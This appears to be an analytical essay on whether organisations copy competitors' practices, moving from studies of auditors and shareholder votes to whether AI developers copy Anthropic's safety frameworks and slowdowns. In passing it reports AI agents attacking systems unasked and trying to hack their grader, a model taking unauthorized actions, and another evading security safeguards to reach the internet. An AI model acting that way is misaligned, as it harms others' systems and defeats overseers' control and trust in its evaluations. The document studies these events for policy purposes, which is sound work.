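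Barnett, Xiao and Zhou (2021), in *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism*, argue that this problem affects much of the research on imitation between organisations. It is worst for the common finding that similar organisations copy one another, because they are also the most likely to share outside influences. They give the example of companies that left the auditor Arthur Andersen after the 2001 accounting scandal at its client Enron. Jensen (2006) found that companies were more likely to leave when others had left, and interpreted this as imitation driven by anxiety about status. But Andersen was collapsing, so every client had a reason to leave.

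Barnett and colleagues used the same collapse for a better test. Andersen's clients had to find a new auditor at a time they had not chosen, so the researchers could check whether they switched to the auditors their rivals already used. The main analysis covered 527 companies that moved to one of the four remaining large auditors. The researchers defined a company's rivals as the next three larger and next three smaller companies in its industry.

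Companies were no more likely to choose an auditor that worked for a rival. The odds of a company choosing an auditor were 17.5% lower if the auditor already worked for a smaller rival, although this result was significant only at the 10% level. There was also no evidence of imitation when the analysis included the auditors of each industry's leading companies. In a second analysis, companies whose auditor took on a larger rival had 61% higher odds of changing auditor the next year, but this result was also significant only at the 10% level.

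This is evidence against the idea that companies copy competitors automatically, but auditors are an unusual case. They see confidential information about customers and investments, and a company may fear that some of it will reach a rival with the same auditor. The estimates are also imprecise. For all rivals together, the margin of error runs from about 22% lower odds of choosing the same auditor to about 21% higher, so some imitation is still possible.

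### Narrow votes on responsible conduct

A responsible practice usually costs money and often carries no such risk of leaking secrets. In *Peer Effects of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Cao, Liang and Zhan (2019) used shareholder votes to test whether companies copy such practices. Shareholders of American companies can propose, for example, that the company cut its greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers compared the rivals of companies where such a proposal narrowly passed with the rivals of companies where one narrowly failed. Companies with 51% and 49% of votes in favour should face much the same pressures, so those pressures can't easily explain a clear difference between their rivals.

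The working paper by Cao and colleagues covers votes from 1997 to 2011 and more than 3,000 rivals, which the researchers identified by comparing product descriptions in companies' annual reports. They measured responsible conduct with ratings that subtract a company's failings from its strengths in four areas: community, diversity, employee relations and the environment. The score can range from −4 to 4, but most companies are close to the average of −0.13, with a standard deviation of 0.42.

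In the year after the vote, rivals scored 0.16 points higher, or nearly two-fifths of a standard deviation, if the proposal had narrowly passed than if it had narrowly failed. If the ratings list six possible strengths in one area, gaining one raises a company's score by a sixth of a point, so the effect is about the same as each rival adding one new initiative.

Rivals also improved on the specific issue that was voted on. After votes on the environment, only their environmental scores rose significantly, and after votes on employee relations, only their employee relations scores did. Companies of similar size and value that did not compete with the voting company showed no significant response.

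The researchers also checked whether financial analysts were spreading practices among the companies they covered. Rivals covered by more analysts responded more strongly, perhaps because they felt more closely watched. But companies that merely shared an analyst with the voting company showed little consistent response, so shared analysts probably do not explain the main result.

The evidence is thinner than the number of rivals suggests. The main estimate rests on 135 votes, and it includes votes up to about 16 percentage points from the 50% line, with a statistical adjustment for how far each was from it. (Narrower and wider ranges gave similar results.)

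It is also unclear what the rivals were responding to. The votes were not binding, and by one measure, passing a proposal raised the chance that the company carried it out by only about 10 percentage points. If rivals had responded only to proposals that companies carried out, each of these would have had to raise rivals' scores by about 0.16 / 0.10 = 1.6 points, almost four standard deviations. That is hard to believe, although other measures show a larger rise in that chance and so imply a smaller effect. Either the estimate of 0.16 is too high or rivals responded largely to the vote itself. They also responded, though less strongly, to proposals that passed but were not carried out. Some may have feared that campaigners would bring the same proposal to their own shareholders next, in which case they were protecting themselves more than following a leader.

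### Rivalry without prestige

The effect appeared mainly where the voting company was under strong competitive pressure, meaning that competitors' products were becoming more like its own. This suggests that rivals copied to keep up. When a proposal passed, rivals' share prices fell by about 0.6%, and they later lost market share, both relative to rivals of companies where the proposal had failed. Sim, in *Corporate social responsibility programmes have ripple effects on other businesses, study says*, quotes Liang's explanation that a passed proposal is bad news for rivals because it threatens them competitively.

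In the working paper, the researchers concluded that competitors were mostly following the crowd without enough information, and took the fall in share prices as a sign that investors disapproved. In the published version, they instead describe the copying as a strategic response to a threat, because share prices fell most for rivals that would find it harder to catch up. Another version of the paper, from 2017, reports that rivals short of money improved their conduct less. A fall in share prices fits both explanations, since investors may expect a company to lose customers or to waste money on copying.

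Competition cannot be the whole explanation, because companies in a formal alliance with the voting company responded almost twice as strongly as its competitors did, and the partners' share prices rose. Partners share information and may gain customers together, so they can learn more from one another than competitors can and have less to fear.

Cao and colleagues did not compare prestigious companies with others, so prestigious ones might have drawn a stronger response. But the study shows that companies can have influence without appearing especially virtuous. Shareholders often bring these proposals because managers have not acted on their own, so a passed proposal is weak evidence of the managers' good intentions. Rivals responded anyway, probably because they cared more about the company's possible effect on their sales than about its motives.

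### Copying only part of a practice

Rivals in this study raised their scores by adding strengths but did not significantly reduce their failings. In the environmental ratings, strengths include recycling and a substantial environmental report, while failings include hazardous waste and heavy emissions. A company could therefore raise its score by publishing a substantial report without cutting its emissions.

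Companies may have good-faith reasons to copy a competitor only in part. Balachandran and Clement (2025), in *When mimicry leads to divergence*, studied professional teams playing the video game Dota 2. Tournaments match teams almost at random, so the researchers could separate a team's decision to copy an opponent from its choice of whom to observe. Teams were more likely to copy how an opponent handled an activity if it depended on the rest of the team's play in similar ways on both teams. This similarity mattered less when the player responsible for the activity had long experience with teammates or communicated with them a lot.

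The same reasoning may explain why universities look to institutions like themselves. Managers can better predict how a practice will work if it comes from an organisation built like their own. Companies may therefore copy more from a less famous competitor that works the way they do, even if a prestigious one attracts the most attention.

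## Do rivals copy an AI developer's safety practices because of its prestige or mission?

The companies that build the most advanced AI models work in similar ways, hire from the same pool of researchers and compete for the same customers, so it should be easy for them to copy one another's safety practices. Part of the mission of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is to influence its rivals. Rivals have adopted several practices soon after Anthropic did, but government summits, outside evaluators and alarming incidents were pushing all the developers in the same direction. In 2026, Anthropic's rival OpenAI slowed some of its work before Anthropic called on the industry to slow down.

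### What each explanation predicts

If rivals copy a company because of its technical standing, we should expect them to copy whichever company has the best models at the time, including when it relaxes a safety practice. If they copy because they believe in its mission, they should copy less when they lose trust in the company, even if its models are improving. If seeing a company make sacrifices for a practice convinces them that it matters, a delayed training run should influence them more than a published policy. And if laws or customers are the cause, companies should adopt a practice around the same deadlines, whoever went first.

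In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes a way for safety practices to spread that does not require rivals to admire Anthropic. He calls the strategy a "race to the top". Many recruits, he writes, choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

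On this account, the recruits care about the mission and the rivals care about losing recruits, much as the companies in Cao and colleagues' study seemed to care about losing sales. A rival would then copy only practices that cost less than the recruits are worth, so cheap practices should spread much more easily than expensive ones. If losing ten researchers a year costs a rival $50 million, it gains by publishing a safety policy that costs $5 million and keeps them, but not by delaying a model at a cost of $500 million.

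The evidence for this route is Amodei's experience recruiting. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about it. They might copy it anyway, but the effect could fade once they noticed it did not help them hire.

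### How safety frameworks spread

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will test its strongest models for severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and how it will respond to any it finds. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025.

| Published | Company |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic |
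| December 2023 | OpenAI |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| June and July 2024 | Naver, Magic |
| February 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (draft) |
| By December 2025 | NVIDIA |

The order in which the companies adopted their safety policies suggests that Anthropic set an example and others followed. Anthropic made the same point in February 2026, noting that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own.

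But METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, had also been developing the idea, and Anthropic credited METR with inspiring its policy. A week after Anthropic published, METR publicly urged other developers to write similar policies. The British government was also asking leading developers to publish their safety policies before it hosted an international summit in November 2023, and in late October OpenAI said it was working on one. OpenAI may have been responding to Anthropic, to METR, to the British government or to its own staff.

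A deadline explains most of the later publication dates. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework a few days before the Seoul announcement, and six of the twelve companies with frameworks by December 2025 published theirs in the month of the Paris summit. Admiration for Anthropic's policy alone would not easily explain why those six waited 17 months and then published in the same month. Despite the promise, six of the sixteen signatories, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, were not among those twelve.

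Laws came too late to explain most of the first frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appeared in July 2025, and California's governor signed a law requiring large developers to publish frameworks that September. By then, at least eleven of the twelve companies had published a framework or a draft. The laws help explain why companies keep their frameworks, since a large developer in California can no longer just withdraw one.

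Anthropic may still have influenced its rivals through governments. Governments could more easily ask for safety frameworks in Seoul, and later require them by law, because a few companies had already shown that the frameworks were practical. Defenders of Anthropic's policy can reasonably count this as influence, but it worked by persuading officials. Once a law was in force, rivals had to comply whatever they thought of Anthropic.

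Technical standing does not explain OpenAI's adoption well either. In September 2023 OpenAI had the strongest model, GPT-4, and Anthropic was a smaller company trying to catch up, so if OpenAI was copying, it was copying a company that was technically behind it.

The companies' safety policies contain few clues about who copied whom. Anthropic defined "AI Safety Levels", OpenAI rated risks from low to critical, and Google DeepMind set "Critical Capability Levels". All three planned to test for dangerous abilities and strengthen safeguards when a model crossed a threshold, but METR had already proposed this approach to everyone, so they may have adopted it from METR rather than from each other.

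### From documents to costly restraint

Following a safety framework can be harder than publishing one. In May 2025, Anthropic released a model with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with a new product that July. OpenAI may not have been copying Anthropic, since each company was acting on its own tests. Their models were improving at a similar pace, so both could have reached the same threshold independently within months of each other.

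OpenAI made a larger sacrifice for safety in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* has a "Critical" threshold for the most dangerous abilities. If a model reaches it during development, OpenAI must add safeguards then, even if it has no plans to release the model. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this threshold in hacking. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing, paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, and slowed Astra's development as its framework required. If Anthropic's example helped bring about OpenAI's framework in 2023, it may have contributed to this restraint almost three years later.

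By then, Anthropic had loosened its own policy. Under earlier versions, it had committed to stop training or releasing a model it could not make safe enough. In February 2026 it replaced this pledge with public goals and regular risk reports, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors kept moving ahead.

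Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives an example of the new goals. The company pays outsiders who find ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and it aimed to build an internal method at least as good as all of them combined. It set this goal in February with a target date of January 2027 and reported completing it in October. Such goals may well make models safer, but a company that sets and grades its own goals gives up less than one that promises to stop.

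The leaders in Gächter and Renner's experiment also gave less when followers gave less than they did. Anthropic's pledge had not led its rivals to make equally firm ones. Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework had allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI's restraint does not seem to have depended on Anthropic's example. A company that took its lead from Anthropic might have loosened its policy after February, but OpenAI slowed Astra six months later because its own framework required it to. OpenAI is only one rival, though, and it had recently had a serious accident.

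### Who slowed down first in 2026?

The accident involved a group of OpenAI's AI agents and the company Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how the agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but he thought more capable agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. In the following months, both companies announced restrictions on their own work.

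| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Slows work on Astra | |
| 18 August | Announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold | |
| About 1 September | | News emerges that it has paused some training |
| By 10 September | Asks Congress for mandatory safety rules | |
| 12 September | Chief executive backs Amodei's call | Amodei calls for slower progress and commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators |
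| 14 September | Describes safety checks before large training runs | |
| 16 November | Begins embedded assessments | |
| 22 November | Publishes data on its progress and proposes common limits | |
| 30 November | Proposes limits on superintelligence, later the same day | Announces a training delay and a 14-day waiting period |

OpenAI was even using the word "pacing" 25 days before Amodei's essay, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). In it, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the latest models it planned to release. The company also tightened its monitoring, which used extra computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used by the work being monitored. It gave the accident and the findings about Astra as its reasons and did not mention any competitor's example.

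Anthropic's first pause also followed unauthorized actions by its own model. Mills and Sabin (2026) first reported this in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, before Amodei published his essay. OpenAI had also asked for regulation by then. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that the company wanted independent assessment, incident reporting and tests that a model would have to pass before release.

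Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. The other was OpenAI's accident. He argued that every leading developer should act as if it had happened to them. Anthropic was therefore responding partly to events at its rival.

Amodei's plan had three steps. Each developer would give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek agreements with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but Amodei also asked governments to require other developers to match it, evidently because he did not expect Anthropic's example to be enough.

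OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed the call that same Saturday. On the Monday, he wrote that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or for permission to coordinate with competitors (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*). It now wrote "safety cases", explicit arguments that a plan is safe, before training runs that it expected to increase capability significantly. Amodei's essay may have prompted Altman to explain this in public, but the practice fits the changes OpenAI had announced in August.

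Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, also responded favourably to the proposal. But praising a proposal requires no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of cooperation until the rival does the equivalent of contributing in the laboratory game.

### What OpenAI did in November

The most likely case of imitation is the use of embedded evaluators. Amodei committed Anthropic to the practice on 12 September, and on 16 November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models and safeguards. The practice is specific and demanding, and OpenAI gave it almost the same name as Anthropic had.

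Other influences were present even in this case. In his November essay, Amodei mentions that a White House agreement on superintelligence had since recommended similar steps to the whole industry. METR had also been working inside companies before either announcement. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they monitored AI. The report also drew on a recent exercise in which testers worked inside a company. An evaluator that works with several developers can carry a practice from one to another even if they don't admire each other. Still, Amodei's public commitment may have made it harder for OpenAI to refuse, especially after Altman endorsed his plan.

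OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* two days later. It covers how the company contains models during research, monitors them when its own staff use them and protects against misuse after release. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published measurements of how well the company's models predict text and suggested using them to set common limits for the industry. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him as admitting that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

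Pachocki links to Amodei's September essay when he mentions shared safety measures in his post. So OpenAI's senior staff were reading Amodei's proposals and publicly building on them, but Pachocki was also setting his own example. Mowshowitz quotes one commentator who thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had.

A common limit on AI training can be hard for rivals to copy. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that the measure, perplexity, depends on how a developer divides text into pieces called tokens. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, each with a total error of 1.4. A company that treats the word as one token gets an average error of 1.4 per token, while a company that splits it into two gets 0.7. Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so on a simple comparison its models would look closer to the limit than they are.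 Rivals could reject a standard like this for technical reasons even if they trusted the company that proposed it.

### The announcements of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend. He calls six weeks very substantial when leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also stresses that no accident forced the decision.

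Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that along with the delay, Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, adds that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. Amodei suggested a legal requirement for all developers of perhaps 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. Conditional cooperators behave this way, giving something first but holding back most of their contribution until others have to match it.

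Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay later that day, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Their essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. It extends the idea of common limits that Pachocki had published eight days earlier, although its timing suggests a reply to Amodei's announcement. Altman and Brockman may have finished it early because of the announcement, or they may have already planned to publish it that day.

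OpenAI did not announce a matching six-week delay or 14-day wait in the part of its plan that Lotz describes. But Lotz notes that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Counting only what happened after 30 November would miss this restraint, which came too early to be a response to Anthropic.

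Neither Lotz nor Nolan reports a similar delay at Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, but a few days would be too short for a company to plan one, and companies can slow down without saying so. Amodei did not expect Chinese developers to follow Anthropic's example, since his plan relies on governments to reach agreements with them.

### Does example work better from the front?

In October, Amodei argued that a company sets an example far more effectively when it is at the frontier. In November he wrote, more mildly, that the race to the top also works for a company that is behind, though less powerfully. He acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

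The size of this advantage matters because it is one of Anthropic's reasons for building such powerful models. Mowshowitz objects that if a company in second place has nearly as much influence, moving into first place gains it little influence while still speeding up its rivals. He adds that the safety standard Anthropic wants others to copy is far too low.

The record is inconclusive. OpenAI published a framework similar to Anthropic's three months after Anthropic did, when Anthropic was behind. OpenAI adopted embedded evaluators two months after Anthropic committed to them, and by then Anthropic was beating OpenAI in Karpf's judgement. We can learn very little from the one-month difference between these delays, because the practices and the outside pressure also differed.

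Shaya Zarkesh, a former Anthropic researcher, replied to Amodei that without trust, setting an example has little effect on rivals. Whether he is right probably depends on the practice. A developer that copies a framework to attract recruits does not need to trust Anthropic, because it benefits whatever Anthropic does next. A developer that delays training falls behind unless others also delay. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI argued on 30 November that a company holding back on its own can fall behind.

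Suppose Anthropic is 12 weeks ahead of a rival and delays by six. If the rival does not delay, Anthropic's lead falls to six weeks. If the rival matches a third of the delay, about the rate at which followers in Nottingham matched their leaders' extra tokens, the lead falls to eight weeks. The lead stays at 12 weeks only if the rival also delays by six.

The rival would also need to know that Anthropic had stopped. Followers in the laboratory see exactly how much the leader gives, but nobody outside Anthropic can easily check whether a training run is under way. Embedded evaluators could confirm that it had stopped, and Amodei calls them the key step in making such commitments verifiable. If they work well, rivals will not have to rely as much on Anthropic's sincerity.

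### Self-interest and poor examples

Karpf thinks Amodei may be sincere but should not be the one to set the pace, since his company is winning the race he wants to slow down. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would protect Anthropic's lead, and Amodei himself writes that coordination would give developers time without taking away their commercial advantage. A delay by Anthropic alone is harder to explain as an attempt to protect its lead, because it gives competitors time to catch up.

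But the delay may have cost Anthropic's shareholders less than it appears. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence, since investors could have been reacting to other news. They may also have thought that better security was worth the wait, or that the delay would help prevent stricter regulation. Rivals who saw the delay as good for business would learn little from it about Anthropic's motives, but they would have a commercial reason to copy it.

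Some safety advocates no longer see Anthropic as a good example. Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared days earlier that Anthropic was not a safe AI developer. Several safety researchers have broken with the company, and some argue that it has pushed the industry towards recursive self-improvement.

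If those critics are right, rivals do follow Anthropic, but mainly in building more powerful models, and its safety practices may have little influence. Rivals lose customers if they don't match a better model, but they may gain customers by not copying a six-week delay. Anthropic's technical standing would then speed up its competitors whether or not they respected the company.

Amodei answers that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, and that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but writes that at other times it does not. Such sacrifices may be good evidence of Anthropic's motives, but they are weaker evidence of its influence, because rivals may not copy them.

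### How a study could measure prestige and mission

No study appears to have measured whether a developer's prestige or mission makes competitors more likely to copy its safety practices. We cannot infer this from the sequence of announcements, because Anthropic's standing, its reputation for sincerity, the models' abilities and government pressure all changed at the same time.

The simplest study would be a survey experiment with the people who advise developers on safety. Each would read about several practices, such as a waiting period after training, and judge whether their own company should adopt them. The researchers would randomly vary whether they described the first company to adopt a practice as a technical leader, and whether they described it as driven by a safety mission. The description of the practice and its cost would stay the same. If advisers recommended a practice 50%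 of the time in one condition and 40% in the other, about 770 answers in total would usually be enough to detect the difference. A hundred people could provide that many by judging eight practices each, if each person's answers were not too alike.

Survey respondents face no consequences for the advice they give, so the researchers would also need to study real decisions. An organisation like METR, which already works privately with several developers, could recommend ten new practices to each of twelve companies. For a random half of the recommendations, it would name the company that already used the practice, with that company's permission, much as some of Karlan and List's fundraising letters named the Gates Foundation. To separate the effect of prestige from that of mission, the named companies should include some technical leaders without a strong reputation for safety and some companies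 that have that reputation but are not technical leaders.

This would produce only 120 decisions. If companies adopted 30% of the practices when METR named nobody, naming a company would have to raise that to about 55% for the study to be likely to detect the effect. The threshold would actually be higher, because decisions within the same company are related. Dated internal documents would help. If OpenAI had begun arranging its embedded assessments before 12 September, for example, Amodei's essay could not have prompted them. If the first draft came the week after and cited Anthropic's commitment, the case for imitation would be much stronger. The arguments that staff used to persuade their managers might then show whether they were thinking of Anthropic's standing, its motives or the researchers they stood to lose.
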